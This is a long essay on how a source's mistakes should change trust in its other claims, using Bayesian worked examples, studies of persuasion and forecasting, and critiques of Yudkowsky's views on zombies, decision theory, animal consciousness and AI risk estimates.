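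A correction matters because it removes the innocent explanations for repeating a flawed argument. If someone has shown the engineers the records of the three sound dams and their next report omits those records again, the engineers can no longer plead ignorance. This holds only if they saw the correction and it was right. Engineers who reply that the three dams used a different gravel, and give their reasons, are disagreeing with their critic, as reliable people often do.

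The reader also needs to know how many arguments somebody checked to find the error. Suppose the engineers have written ten reports, with the same 10 and 40 per cent error rates and each report independent of the others. A councillor who reads all ten and finds exactly one with a basic error should *raise* trust from 0.6 to about 0.94, because incompetent engineers would almost certainly have made more. But if a rival firm searches the ten reports and will publicise one error if it finds any, a councillor who hears only about that error should lower trust to about 0.50, since even competent engineers would probably slip somewhere in ten reports. A list of someone's worst mistakes is filtered in a similar way. Trust should fall to 0.27 only if the councillor picked a single report without knowing its contents and found an error in it.

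### Errors, bias and lies

Low trust can mean that a source doesn't know the truth or won't tell it. Young and de‐Wit (2025), in *The Bias‐and‐Expertise Model*, describe an earlier model that separates the two. Expertise determines whether a source's beliefs are accurate or random, and trustworthiness determines whether the source states those beliefs or their opposite. An honest source with no expertise therefore makes random claims, while an expert liar makes claims that tend to be false. The liar is more useful to anyone who knows the expert is lying.

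Real liars say whatever suits them, which is sometimes true. Young and de‐Wit imagine a politician who has defended one disastrous policy after another, all passed by the same party. An interviewer then asks about one of that party's policies that the listener knows was a success. A model that tracks only reliability, or only expertise and honesty, predicts that the politician will be wrong again and criticise the policy, whereas everyone expects the politician to praise it.

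Young and de‐Wit therefore add bias, which can come from bad information, bad reasoning or an intention to mislead. A fully biased source supports its own side whatever the facts. Suppose a source has a 60 per cent chance of being an expert, non-experts answer at random, and there is a 50 per cent chance that the source is fully biased towards announcing dangers. Its warning then has a likelihood ratio of only 1.5. But if it announces that something is safe, the ratio in favour of safety is 4, the same as for a source with no bias.

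The direction of someone's errors matters as well as their number. If all of an advocacy group's mistakes exaggerate a danger, readers should give its warnings less weight but take its reassurances seriously. The opposite applies to a manufacturer whose mistakes all play the danger down. Mistakes split evenly between the two directions suggest plain incompetence, and give readers less reason to treat warnings and reassurances differently.

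Dan Davies, a British writer on finance, gave a stricter rule for dishonest sources in a 2004 blog post on the case for the Iraq war: "Fibbers' forecasts are worthless." He had learned it at business school, from cases in which people made false projections to get a project approved. He meant that a manager can't make a dishonest forecast useful by lowering it. An honest optimist who always overestimates profits by a third is still useful, because the manager can correct for the habit. But someone who picks whatever number will win approval would pick it whether the project was good or bad, so the number is no evidence either way (its likelihood ratio is one) and can't be corrected.

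This is right for forecasts that nobody can check and that the forecaster badly wants people to believe, but it is too strong as a rule about everything a liar says. People who lie about profits usually give their correct address, and a known liar's admission that hurts their own interests can be good evidence. Davies also urged companies to compare finished projects with the original forecasts, which lets managers judge forecasters by their record instead of by a suspicion of dishonesty.

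The rule also applies only if a false statement was deliberate, which a reader can seldom tell. Suppose the councillor thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that the engineers hid the three dams on purpose and a 90 per cent chance that they didn't know about them. Using the table's figures, trust should be 0.9 × 0.27 + 0.1 × 0.07, or about 0.25, which is only slightly below the 0.27 that would apply if the councillor had ruled out a lie. If the likely innocent explanation was a slip, the same suspicion would lower trust from 0.55 to 0.50. A vague suspicion of dishonesty should therefore have a small effect, and treating an opponent as a proven liar because one of their errors helped their case is a mistake.

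### How people revise their trust

People revise their trust in roughly the direction these models predict, though there is less evidence of this for flawed arguments than for strange claims. Collins and colleagues gave participants short texts in which a reliable or unreliable speaker made an expected or unexpected claim. Each participant saw texts with only one of the four combinations. In one text, Michael, a clinical nurse specialist, recommended drinking plenty of fluids for a severe cough. In other versions, he recommended valium, was described as a drug addict, or both.

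In one experiment, 99 people rated from 0 to 10 how convincing the claim was, before and after learning who had made it. In another, 131 people rated the speaker's reliability before and after reading the claim. Collins and colleagues then repeated both experiments, with 79 new participants in each. The table gives the estimated average changes.

| Rating | First experiments | Repeats |
|---|---|---|
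| Claim, after learning of a reliable speaker | +1.84 | +2.23 |
| Claim, after learning of an unreliable speaker | −0.72 | −1.73 |
| Speaker, after an expected claim | +0.45 | +0.51 |
| Speaker, after an unexpected claim | −1.12 | −0.20 |

The speaker and the claim each changed how people viewed the other. The last figure in the table is inconclusive because the data were compatible with no change. The "unexpected" claims may have seemed less odd to the later participants. Before participants learned who the speaker was, they rated those claims an average of 2.96 out of 10 for convincingness in the first experiment and 4.31 in the repeat.

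A final experiment, with 416 people, did not mention reliability. Participants read that Michael had told someone either the expected or the unexpected thing about coughs, and then rated his separate claim that a new medicine could prevent heart attacks and strokes. They found this claim 0.64 points less convincing after the unexpected remark. Without prompting, they made the same kind of inference as the councillor did about the bridge.

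People believed a claim less after an unreliable speaker made it, which fits Olsson and Angere's model better than Bovens and Hartmann's. But this is weak evidence that people think drug addicts are usually wrong about medicine.

Participants rated how "convincing" a claim was, and a claim can sound less convincing coming from a drug addict without seeming less likely to be true. Madsen, Hahn and Pilditch studied how people revise their trust in several sources at once and found support for Bovens and Hartmann's account of how this happens.

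Collins and colleagues varied how surprising a claim was, not how well it was argued, and Michael gave no argument. Research on persuasion comes closer to testing flawed arguments. In a well-known 1981 experiment, Richard Petty and colleagues played students a tape that gave either strong or weak arguments for a compulsory final exam. Researchers who run such experiments often mention in passing that the quality of the arguments affected how expert the source seemed, but this was a check on their method and seldom their main question.

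Times Higher Education's *Findings* describes an experiment in which a professor or a school student argued for a tunnel beneath Rotterdam harbour. Volunteers responded better to ambiguous arguments when they came from the professor. When the arguments were weak, they reacted far more negatively to the professor and his message. Perhaps they expected more of a professor, in which case a weak argument would be stronger evidence against him than against a school student. Hahn, Harris and Corner's *Argument Content and Argument Source* also varied both argument and source, using an invented energy drink as the topic. Good arguments from a reliable source were more convincing than the sum of the two effects would predict. This doesn't show how far a bad argument lowers trust in its author's next claim.

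Even people who correctly identify the better source may not rely on it more. Krogulska, Izdebska and colleagues (2023), in *Whom to trust?*, showed 72 students easy trivia questions along with answers from two supposed earlier participants, one right 83 per cent of the time and the other 50 per cent. The students were then given 288 hard questions, most with an answer from one of the two. Afterwards, more students named the better source correctly than incorrectly, but as a group they had not borrowed its answers more often. In a second experiment, participants who had studied the correct answers immediately before the test did borrow more from the better source. When a day passed between study and test, the difference disappeared.

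Judging sources by how surprising their claims are can also polarize a group. Hahn, Merdes and von Sydow (2024), in *Knowledge through social networks*, simulated groups of agents trying to work out whether a single claim was true. Some agents lowered their trust in any source that contradicted their current belief, while others gave every source the same fixed trust. The two strategies were about equally accurate, but the agents who adjusted their trust were more likely to split into camps that were almost certain of opposite answers, even when they learned only from the world and not from each other.

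Hahn and colleagues contrast this strategy with checking a source's reports against what happened, as a laboratory does with a new pregnancy test. Finding a flaw in an argument should be closer to the laboratory's check, because a false premise is false whether or not the reader accepts the conclusion. But belief bias can make readers see an error that isn't there because they dislike the conclusion. It helps to ask someone who accepts the conclusion whether the flaw is real.

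### Checking the argument instead of the author

Trust matters less when a reader can check the argument. In Yudkowsky's 2007 essay *Argument Screens Off Authority*, a famous geologist and a teenage delinquent make equally odd statements about rocks, and a listener sensibly believes the geologist. Both then give full, equally good technical arguments, and their references check out. If the listener can follow the arguments, the geologist is now at most slightly more credible.

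Yudkowsky explains this as a chain of causes. If a claim is true, there tends to be evidence for it, and experts who see the evidence come to believe the claim. An expert's belief is thus a sign that good evidence exists. Once the listener has seen the evidence, the sign adds nothing:

$$P(\text{truth} \mid \text{argument}, \text{expert}) = P(\text{truth} \mid \text{argument})$$

Statisticians call this screening off. Yudkowsky illustrates it with a sprinkler that sometimes runs at night and makes the pavement slippery. Darkness is a reason to expect slippery pavement, but it adds no further reason once someone knows the sprinkler is on.

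If the councillor could check every premise and step of the bridge report, it would hardly matter whether trust in the engineers was 0.6 or 0.07. The same holds for a source with an excellent reputation. Yudkowsky says he found a small error in a book by the physicist E. T. Jaynes, and the algebra settled the matter even though he ranks Jaynes's authority on probability well above his own. A reader who has fully checked an argument no longer needs to trust its author to judge the conclusion, but still learns from the argument how well the author reasons.

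In most real arguments the screening is incomplete, because some premises rest on trust. Collins and colleagues distinguish a source that vouches for a claim from one that passes on evidence, like a laboratory that reports a blood test to a doctor. The doctor may reason perfectly from the result and still be wrong if the laboratory mixed up the samples. The engineers' table of twelve dams is evidence of this kind. If it is accurate, it raises the probability of cracks from 10 per cent to about 75. A councillor who is 90 per cent sure of the table should therefore put the probability of cracks at about 69 per cent, and one who is 27 per cent sure should put it at about 28. Even if both follow the argument equally well, they differ only because they trust its authors to different degrees.

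Yudkowsky accepts that reliance on authority never quite disappears. A better authority is more likely to know of any opposing evidence, and hearing the evidence a speaker considered cannot make up for what the speaker missed. Some steps in an argument also depend on intuitions that take thirty years to acquire. He therefore thinks people should believe a statement about probability slightly more if it comes from Jaynes than if it comes from him.

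Robin Hanson objected in the comments that only a few technical fields ever produce complete arguments for audiences able to follow them. He added that the arguments people present are often a small fraction of what convinced them. Someone replied that this was true, but that people usually defer too much when they could partly evaluate the arguments themselves. Much later, another commenter argued that the opposite mistake had become common, because popular cranks often explain themselves better than experts do and their listeners overestimate how much of the technical argument they have understood. A partial check may miss a flaw that can by itself invalidate the argument.

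Both mistakes are real, and which one a reader should worry about depends on how much of the argument they can check. Yudkowsky himself made an exception for global warming. He wrote that so many observations bear on it that lay readers will do even worse trying to check the evidence than trying to decide which authority to trust.

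## Whether mistakes on one subject predict mistakes on another

The engineers' warnings about the dam and the bridge were both about engineering. Suppose the engineers now recommend that the town's schools change how they teach reading. A councillor who knows about their error over the dams, but nothing about teaching, has to decide whether that error should affect how much to trust the recommendation.

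Readers need sources most on the subjects they know least about, so they often test a source on a subject they know and apply the result to one they don't. This works only if the quality of someone's reasoning on the first subject predicts its quality on the second.

In the earlier calculation, the dam error lowered the councillor's trust from 0.6 to 0.27. Let *c* be the probability that the engineers' reliability on the new subject is the same as their reliability about dams. Otherwise the two are unrelated, and trust on the new subject stays at 0.6. After the error, trust on the new subject should be

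$$0.27c + 0.6(1-c)$$

If *c* is 0.9 for bridges and 0.2 for the teaching of reading, trust falls to about 0.30 on bridges but only to about 0.53 on reading. A claim that began with a probability of 0.2 would then rise to 0.32 if the engineers asserted it about bridges and to 0.45 if they asserted it about reading, compared with 0.50 if they had made no error.

*c* depends on the kind of error as well as on the subjects. Engineers who haven't read the dam records lack knowledge they wouldn't need in a classroom. Someone who lies about dams will probably lie about schools when it suits them, and someone who claims certainty on little evidence may well do so on every subject.

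### Gell-Mann amnesia and Velikovsky

The novelist Michael Crichton thought people too seldom treat a source's mistakes on one subject as a reason to doubt it on others. In a 2002 speech called "Why Speculate?", he described reading a newspaper article on a subject one knows well, which for him was show business and for his friend Murray Gell-Mann was physics. The reader is exasperated to find that the reporter has misunderstood everything, sometimes even reversing cause and effect, but then turns to the foreign news and believes it. Crichton named this "Gell-Mann amnesia", joking that a famous name would make the effect sound more important.

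Mistakes in a newspaper's coverage of one subject predict mistakes in its coverage of others if the same faults, such as short deadlines and editors who don't check, affect every page. But different reporters write the different pages, physics is harder to report than an election result, and readers may remember one terrible article better than ten adequate ones. A bad physics story should considerably lower a reader's trust in the paper's next physics story but barely affect their trust in its football scores.

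In *Worlds in Collision* (1950), the psychiatrist Immanuel Velikovsky argued that Jupiter had thrown out Venus as a comet, whose close passes by the Earth caused disasters recorded in the Bible and other ancient texts. The astronomer Carl Sagan recalled discussing the book with a distinguished professor of Semitic studies, who thought the ancient history was nonsense but was impressed by the astronomy, while Sagan thought roughly the opposite.

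Each specialist had checked one part of Velikovsky's book and given the other part the benefit of the doubt. If either had assumed that Velikovsky was careless in both, he would have been right. But a reader who asks both specialists doesn't need that assumption, because together they have checked both parts. The story also shows that when a book impresses someone outside its field, that is little evidence that the book is right.

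### Using settled questions to find reliable dissenters

In *The Correct Contrarian Cluster* (2009), Yudkowsky proposed using the same inference to find people worth listening to. He guessed that people who reject one standard view are more likely than average to reject others, and that some of them reason well while others just like to dissent. To tell them apart, he suggested polling ten thousand educated people on a long list of controversies, including a few whose answers are already certain, and checking what else the people who got those right believe. If they were unusually likely to think cold fusion is real, he would look into it more carefully.

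It is hard to choose the certain answers. Yudkowsky offered three: that there is no God, that every possible outcome of a quantum event happens in some branch of reality (the "many-worlds" interpretation), and that there could not be "zombies" physically identical to people but without consciousness. He admitted that these questions have more in common with each other than with a question about diet, and that a more varied list would be more likely to include a wrong answer. But the original list already carries that risk, since physicists still argue about many-worlds and philosophers about zombies. A test with disputed answers mainly identifies people who agree with the person who set it. One commenter, who had studied interpretations of quantum theory for years, complained that Yudkowsky had made many-worlds a benchmark of rationality while apparently overlooking some of its rivals.

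The essay was partly a reply to Robin Hanson, who had argued in *Contrarian Excuses*, on his blog Overcoming Bias, that contrarian views are on average less accurate than standard ones. So a dissenter who wants outsiders to make an exception should point to some sign that they can see and that correlates with being right. Yudkowsky doubted that such general signs would work and preferred to examine the arguments, with the poll as a fallback.

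When someone pointed out that a contrarian may just be conforming to a small group, Hanson replied in the comments with one suggestion, which was to ask the respondents whom they know as well as what they think. An example in Scott Alexander's essay on the same idea, *The General Factor Of Correctness* (Slate Star Codex, 2015), shows why this matters. Economists are evenly split between two schools. In a survey, 66 per cent of one school and 33 per cent of the other say they believe that people reached the Americas before the Clovis culture, and archaeologists later confirm that they did. This seems to be a reason to prefer the first school's economics. But if its members all learned their archaeology from one popular teacher, their success reflects only one person's good judgement or luck.

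People also make mistakes when they test a source on a subject they know well. A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay pointed out that Bertrand Russell had tested Hegel this way. Russell supposed that there must be something in Hegel's system until he read Hegel on the philosophy of mathematics, a subject Russell knew well, and thought that what Hegel had written was nonsense. Russell claimed that Hegel thought calculus needs infinitely small quantities, but another commenter checked Hegel's writing and found that he had attacked such quantities at length.

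Yudkowsky gave Eric Falkenstein, who disputes the standard theory of financial risk, as an example of the kind of dissenter who makes him take notice. According to a later comment, Falkenstein wrote in 2016 that he did not believe in evolution by natural selection, which Yudkowsky's essay treats as beyond dispute. The commenter took this as moderate evidence against Falkenstein's earlier work. It would be stronger evidence if Falkenstein had rejected evolution and the standard theory of risk for the same sort of reason.

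### Adelstein's case against Yudkowsky

Matthew Adelstein, a philosophy student and blogger, applied the test to Eliezer Yudkowsky, whom he had once admired. In *Eliezer Yudkowsky Is Frequently, Confidently, Egregiously Wrong* (2023), he wrote that Yudkowsky sounds persuasive on subjects Adelstein knows nothing about, such as quantum physics, but that he finds Yudkowsky's views completely unreasonable on nearly every subject he does know, apart from advice on how to reason. He gave three main examples.

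Physicalism is the view that physical facts determine everything, including who is conscious. A philosophical zombie would match a person atom for atom, and so behave identically, but would have no experiences. Some philosophers argue that if such a being is possible, physical facts alone don't determine who is conscious, so physicalism is false.

Yudkowsky objects that a zombie would talk about its inner life just as people do. If removing consciousness would change nothing that anyone says or does, then consciousness has no effects, a view called epiphenomenalism. People would then be describing their consciousness correctly only by an astonishing coincidence.

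Adelstein replies that this refutes epiphenomenalism but not the zombie argument. He imagines a ghost called Casper who occasionally makes a planet vanish by wishing it away. Another world could lack Casper but have a law of nature that makes the same planets vanish at the same moments. The two worlds would be physically identical, even though Casper has effects in the first. Similarly, someone who thinks zombies are possible can hold that consciousness moves people's limbs in this world and that something else moves zombies' limbs in theirs. David Chalmers, the best-known defender of the zombie argument, had made much the same objection in a comment on Yudkowsky's original essay. He added that he accepted the possibility of zombies without endorsing epiphenomenalism.

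Yudkowsky answered Chalmers that zombies without whatever makes people write about consciousness would be writing papers about it "for literally no reason". In 2023 he told Adelstein that he had never thought philosophers openly derive epiphenomenalism from zombies, only that they are confused about what the thought experiment shows. But his essay had called epiphenomenalism the "standard term" for the view supposedly proved by the possibility of zombies. The essay's claim is wrong, and the encyclopedia article he cited to show he was being fair contradicts it.

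A commenter with a doctorate in the philosophy of consciousness agreed that Yudkowsky was mistaken but thought the error was subtle. The commenter had seen far worse confusions when marking undergraduate work, and noted that many philosophers of mind think the possibility of zombies leads to epiphenomenalism, given some plausible further assumptions. Adelstein conceded that he had exaggerated a bit. So Yudkowsky was at fault for misreporting what his opponents believe. He also holds a disputed view about what their argument implies, for which he has given reasons.

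**Functional decision theory.** A decision theory is a rule for choosing between actions. Philosophers often test these rules on Newcomb's problem, in which a player can take either box A alone or both box A and box B. A very accurate predictor has put a million dollars in box A if she expected the player to take only that box, and nothing if she expected the player to take both. Box B always holds a thousand dollars. Causal decision theory recommends the action that will cause the best result, which is taking both boxes, since the money is already in place. Evidential decision theory recommends the action that gives the player most reason to expect a good result. People who take only box A nearly always get the million, so it recommends taking only box A.

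Yudkowsky and Soares reject both theories. In their functional decision theory, a person chooses as if setting the output of their decision procedure everywhere it runs, including in the predictor's simulation of them. A person who follows this theory also takes only box A.

The philosopher William MacAskill devised a case against functional decision theory. Someone must choose between a left box, which is free, and a right box, which costs $100. A long-dead predictor, who errs once in a trillion trillion cases, put a bomb in the left box if and only if she expected the person to choose the right one. She left a note saying that she did expect this, so the bomb is there. The theory still recommends the left box, because people whose decision procedure picks it almost never find a bomb there and so save $100, even though this person would knowingly burn to death.

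Adelstein calls such results insane, and many philosophers would agree. But they are consequences of the theory, which some people accept, and the rival theories have odd consequences too. Followers of causal decision theory get a thousand dollars in Newcomb's problem when others get a million. Under evidential decision theory, people should give up smoking in an imaginary world where smoking is harmless but more common among those with a lesion that causes cancer. Decision theorists disagree about which of these results should rule a theory out, so this example is poor evidence of a blunder.

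Adelstein says he knows much less about decision theory than about zombies, and he relies heavily on MacAskill and on Wolfgang Schwarz, a philosopher who reviewed Yudkowsky and Soares's paper for a journal. One of Schwarz's objections concerns a man who knows that having children would make him miserable. The man believes that his father faced the same choice and followed functional decision theory. If following the theory meant not having children, the man might never have been born, and he would rather exist miserably than not at all. So under the theory he should have children, although his existence no longer depends on what he decides.

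Schwarz thought the theory was wrong and the paper had serious problems. The journal rejected it, but he had recommended letting the authors resubmit it after major revisions. The commenter with the doctorate considered this an exceptional achievement for people with no formal training in philosophy. Soares later defended the theory with Ben Levinstein, a professional philosopher, in the *Journal of Philosophy*, one of the most selective journals in the field. Publication there suggests that competent people can believe the theory, though it doesn't make the theory true.

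**Animal consciousness.** In a Facebook debate, Yudkowsky said that pigs and almost all other animals are almost certainly not conscious. He thinks an experience requires a mind that models itself, an "inner listener", and that pigs lack one. Adelstein replies that other mammals have the brain structures and activity patterns that accompany consciousness in humans, react to injury as people do, and become addicted to many of the same drugs. He adds that people reflect on themselves least during some of their most intense experiences, such as blind panic, so Yudkowsky's theory implies that those experiences are faint or absent. Yudkowsky accepted some of these consequences. He seriously considered the idea that he is conscious only when he wonders whether he is, and said he would not be very surprised if children developed inner listeners at about six.

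The commenter with the doctorate called Yudkowsky's view an extreme minority position, but one that serious experts have held. The philosopher Peter Carruthers argued for years that animals lack consciousness because they cannot think about their own thoughts, before changing his mind. Adelstein puts the chance that nearly all mammals are conscious at 92 per cent, so he can't treat the opposite view as plainly false. His better complaint is with Yudkowsky's confidence. When someone pointed out that most experts disagreed with him, Yudkowsky said what he *expected* their arguments to be, which suggests that he hadn't read them. Even if pigs turn out to have no experiences, near-certainty is hard to justify on that basis.

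### What the examples imply about AI

Adelstein concludes that Yudkowsky's belief in a claim is virtually no evidence for it. He is milder about AI, which he calls a genuine risk and a subject outside his own expertise, and he thinks Yudkowsky has probably done more good than harm by warning about it. But he quotes Jacob Cannell, who says he has studied neuroscience and computer hardware in depth and who thinks Yudkowsky is badly wrong about how efficient the brain is. Adelstein admits that he doesn't know the physical limit in dispute, so he is deferring to Cannell on this point.

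Yudkowsky's reply used the same kind of inference. He answered the points about the brain and about zombies, then stopped, saying that he had taken them in order rather than choosing the weakest. Since Adelstein was wrong about those, he argued, readers could expect the rest of the post to be no better. Taking points in order is a reasonable way to avoid picking easy targets, but two points are a small sample, and Adelstein was largely right about one of them. On the other, a critic in the discussion argued that Yudkowsky had refuted a stronger claim than Cannell's. In any case, an error about zombies would be little evidence of an error about whether pigs are conscious.

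Adelstein and Yudkowsky also judge people by the same question but expect opposite answers. In 2009, Yudkowsky proposed disbelief in zombies as a mark of good judgement, while Adelstein finds the zombie argument convincing and counts Yudkowsky's rejection of it as bad judgement. A reader with no opinion about zombies can't use the question to judge either of them. The misreported encyclopedia article and the unread arguments about animals are more useful, because a reader can recognise those faults without knowing who is right about consciousness.

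### How general reasoning skill is

Whether faults like these should lower trust in what a person says about AI depends on how far people's habits of reasoning extend across subjects. The psychologists Keith Stanovich and Richard West found that people who do well on one kind of reasoning problem tend to do somewhat better on others, so there is some general skill. But in *On the Relative Independence of Thinking Biases and Cognitive Ability* (2008), they reported that several well-known biases had almost no relation to students' scores on college entrance tests. One of these was myside bias, the habit of judging evidence in favour of what one already believes. Maggie Toplak and Stanovich had earlier found that people who showed a lot of myside bias on one issue were not especially likely to show it on another.

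It is hard to predict a source's bias on one subject from its bias on another. A person may be fair about monetary policy and badly biased about animals because they care about only one of them. Hanson makes a related claim in a post that Alexander quotes in Slate Star Codex's *CONSTANT VIGILANCE!* (2014). He thinks that people have a limited amount of rationality, and that almost nobody can see every topic without substantial bias. Alexander disagreed.

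Forecasting gives better evidence of a general skill, because forecasts can eventually be checked against events. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), the psychologist Philip Tetlock reported on about two decades of predictions by 284 experts on politics and economics. Specialists were hardly more accurate about their own region than well-informed people who specialised in something else. Accuracy depended more on how the experts thought than on what they specialised in. Those who drew on many ideas and readily changed their minds did better than those who explained everything by one big theory. The second group did especially badly on long-range forecasts in their own specialities.

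Tetlock later helped run the Good Judgment Project, in which thousands of volunteers estimated the chances of world events. Individual accuracy in one year correlated at about 0.65 with accuracy in the next, where 1 would mean that everyone kept the same rank. About 70 per cent of the "superforecasters", the top 2 per cent, kept that status the following year. Alexander cites reports that the best volunteers beat professional intelligence analysts by as much as 30 per cent, and that one of them was a pharmacist who knew little about international affairs. But he points out that nearly all of this forecasting concerned international affairs, and he would like to see the same people forecast sports results, industry trends and what the next space probe will find.

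His own data from a survey of LessWrong readers covered more varied subjects and showed much weaker links. He built a rough measure of calibration, which is how well people's stated probabilities match how often they turn out to be right. It correlated at 0.14 with IQ, 0.13 with belief in global warming and 0.06 with support for immigration. The largest of these accounts for only about 2 per cent of the variation between people. Whether to support immigration has no known right answer, so the last figure may reflect something other than good judgement.

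Alexander also warns that people who are wrong about everything could make being right look like a general skill. Someone who lives in a delusional fantasy will hold false beliefs on every subject, but this doesn't show that people who are better than average on one subject are better on others. A reader may therefore learn more about a source from a belief in Bigfoot than from a correct belief about early American settlement.

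This research suggests that *c* is fairly high for neighbouring subjects that call for the same sort of judgement, and low for distant ones. There is little direct evidence on whether mistakes in philosophy of mind predict mistakes about AI. Philosophers hardly ever get the regular feedback that forecasters do, so the habits Tetlock measured may not be the ones Adelstein criticises.

### Experts outside their own field

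Alexander suspects that selection also affects the everyday examples that seem to show great ability failing to carry over to other subjects, because brilliant people with foolish beliefs are memorable and ordinary people may hold foolish beliefs more often. Linus Pauling, for example, won a Nobel Prize for chemistry and then claimed that huge doses of vitamin C could prevent or cure a wide range of diseases. Isaac Newton spent years on alchemy and biblical prophecy.

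The philosopher Nathan Ballantyne discusses Pauling in *Epistemic Trespassing* (2019). He defines a trespasser as someone competent in one field who passes judgement on questions in another, where they lack the evidence or the skills. Trespassers often defend themselves by saying that their skills transfer. Ballantyne accepts that this is possible but thinks they need good reason to believe it. It is hard for them to judge whether their skills transfer, because they often lack the knowledge they would need to notice their mistakes.

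Ballantyne's argument also limits what a reader can infer from a trespasser's errors. Pauling's errors about vitamins cast no doubt on his work on chemical bonds, because he didn't need to know medicine to master chemistry. A defender of Yudkowsky could argue that his errors about zombies likewise cast no doubt on his work on AI, since he has worked on AI risk for more than twenty years and has only dabbled in the study of animal minds. This is a fair reply to the charge of ignorance, but a much weaker one to the charge that he is sure of things he hasn't studied, because that habit could affect his work on AI too.

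But assessing the risk from AI involves computer science, economics, the study of how minds work and guesses about what governments and companies will do. Ballantyne observes that nearly everyone trespasses outside their expertise on mixed questions like this. A machine-learning professor who dismisses the risk is an expert on how AI systems learn, but perhaps not on whether companies would stop building a dangerous one. Readers who discount Yudkowsky's views for leaving his field should also discount the professor's views on questions outside machine learning.

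Hanson is more optimistic about crossing between fields in Overcoming Bias' *How to Be a Usually Right Contrarian*. He recommends learning the main accepted results of many fields and looking for places where two fields contradict each other. Both results come from experts, so someone who works out which field is right can contradict the other and still usually be correct. Hanson says that working this out often isn't very hard, but Ballantyne's warning applies to that step. The method does at least start from what specialists believe, which Yudkowsky apparently hadn't checked in the case of animals.

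### A fair sample of someone's errors

How much three errors matter depends on how they were found, as with the engineers' ten reports. Suppose a writer has given confident opinions on 30 subjects, with the same starting trust and error rates as before (10 per cent for a reliable source and 40 per cent for an unreliable one). If a reader picks three subjects at random and finds a bad mistake in each, trust should fall to about 0.02. If a critic instead searches all 30 subjects and publishes three bad mistakes, trust should fall only to about 0.47, because a reliable writer would have a 59 per cent chance of making at least three.

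One of Adelstein's critics objected that anybody who writes on many subjects will get some wrong, and that three examples can't support the word "frequently". Others replied that the three were among the subjects Yudkowsky is best known for, and that decision theory is one of his main contributions. Adelstein also claims that Yudkowsky is wrong on nearly every subject Adelstein knows, which partly answers the objection. The subjects Adelstein knows are a much fairer sample than the errors he could find, provided he remembers his agreements as well as his disagreements. But the subjects he knows best are mostly philosophical, so the sample is better evidence of how reliable Yudkowsky is on philosophy than on anything else.

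A better test would fix the list of subjects before anyone looked at the answers. It would leave out cases where the writer agreed with the experts, as Alexander suggests, because anyone can score well by repeating the consensus. It would also compare the writer with other people who disagree with experts. If Hanson is right that most contrarian views are false, a contrarian who is wrong only half the time is doing well.

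A comparison of writers' mistakes across subjects would have to leave out many disputes because nobody has settled them. Scoring a writer on these would mostly record the scorer's own opinions. *Losing Faith In Contrarianism* lists popular examples, such as the claims that medicine doesn't improve health and that sleep is overrated. Very clever people write long defences of these claims, others write criticisms, and readers no longer know what to think.

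Even on settled questions, judging people only by who turned out to be right can mislead. A commenter on Alexander's essay gave the example of Antarctica. Aristotle believed in a southern continent for bad reasons, and the explorer Matthew Flinders dismissed the idea in 1814, after many voyages had gone further and further south without finding one. Flinders was wrong but had the better evidence. Others replied that he was too confident, because so much of the far south was still unexplored.

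Some claims also need more than one verdict. Yudkowsky once claimed that he could tell from reading economics blogs that the Bank of Japan's policy was costing the country trillions of dollars. One critic thought he had picked the right economist to follow but had greatly exaggerated the cost. The most useful information is this difference between his choice of expert and his estimate, and a single score of right or wrong would lose it.

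Critics' lists of mistakes need checking too. Ben Garfinkel published *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, a critical account of Yudkowsky's record, and later wrote that readers' comments had made him doubt one of his examples. He said he would now add caveats to it or leave it out. Most of his other examples are predictions about technology, a subject closer to AI risk than zombies or pigs, so they are a better test of Yudkowsky's warnings.

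## Whether frequent error cancels the value of original ideas

### Ideas to check and probabilities to adopt

A source that is usually wrong can still be worth reading if its claims are worth checking. Suppose a town's engineers send the council twenty warnings a year and call each one 90 per cent certain, but only one in twenty turns out to be right. The council should not treat the next warning as 90 per cent likely to be right. But if an inspection takes an afternoon and a real fault could kill people, the council should still inspect every time.

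In *Rule Thinkers In, Not Out*, Alexander (2019) defends reading people for their ideas despite their mistakes. His examples include Isaac Newton, who searched the Bible for hidden codes, and the psychologist Steven Pinker, who lost some readers' respect over his remarks about AI. Alexander compares such a thinker to a black box that produces theories. Even if half the theories were false, scientists would treasure the box, because testing a theory is usually much easier than thinking of a good one. He concludes that readers should value a thinker for one excellent idea and not dismiss them for one terrible one.

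Testing a thinker's ideas to find the few that are right is worthwhile only if the tests are quick and reliable. Suppose one in 100 of the ideas is right, and a right idea saves a reader 1,000 hours of work. If a check takes five hours and is never wrong, the reader saves an average of five hours per idea checked. Now suppose that one false idea in 20 passes the check and wastes 200 hours. False ideas then waste an average of 9.9 hours per idea checked, which is more than the five hours saved, so the reader would do better to ignore the thinker. Only about one in six of the ideas that pass would be right.

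False ideas survive more often when the writer is persuasive, and arguments about AI that nobody has built yet are especially hard to test. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher at Google DeepMind, wrote in a comment on *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* that several coherent but conflicting views often all seem compelling, without history having clearly refuted any of them. Alexander himself recommends more caution with ideas that are untestable or could do social harm. Arguments for AI risk partly fit that description, because they are hard to test and call for expensive action.

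### Garfinkel's examples

In 2022 Yudkowsky published an essay saying that humanity was almost certain to die from AI and could only try to "die with dignity". Ben Garfinkel, a researcher on AI governance, noticed that the essay alarmed many people although it contained hardly any new arguments. They seemed to be adopting Yudkowsky's probability because it was his. Garfinkel responded with *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, which argues that people should give Yudkowsky's view on the size of the risk no more weight than that of any other clever person who has thought about it for a long time.

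Garfinkel takes the danger seriously. He put the chance of an existential catastrophe this century from misaligned AI, meaning AI whose goals conflict with ours, at a low to middle single-digit percentage. He called this extremely high and thought that AI might deserve more attention than any other existential risk. He also recommended reading Yudkowsky's arguments, so he objects only to relying on Yudkowsky's probability estimates.

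His two clearest examples are old. In an essay last revised in 1999, when he was about twenty, Yudkowsky guessed that advanced nanotechnology, machines that could build things atom by atom, would arrive by 2010. He thought it virtually certain that someone would deliberately misuse these machines, perhaps destroying the planet. He wanted superintelligent AI to arrive first. In 2001 he expected his own small team to build an AI that would surpass people between 2005 and 2020, probably around 2008 or 2010. The Singularity Institute also started work on a programming language called Flare, which, according to its documentation, would solve problems that no other language realistically could.

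Some commenters thought it unfair to bring up work from Yudkowsky's youth, and one compared the nanotechnology prediction to a bad school essay. Garfinkel replied that few young people decide that a new technology will probably kill everyone within a decade, then found an organisation and spend years on the problem. The prediction also closely resembles the one Yudkowsky now makes about AI. Both points seem right, though a mistake should count for less at twenty than at forty.

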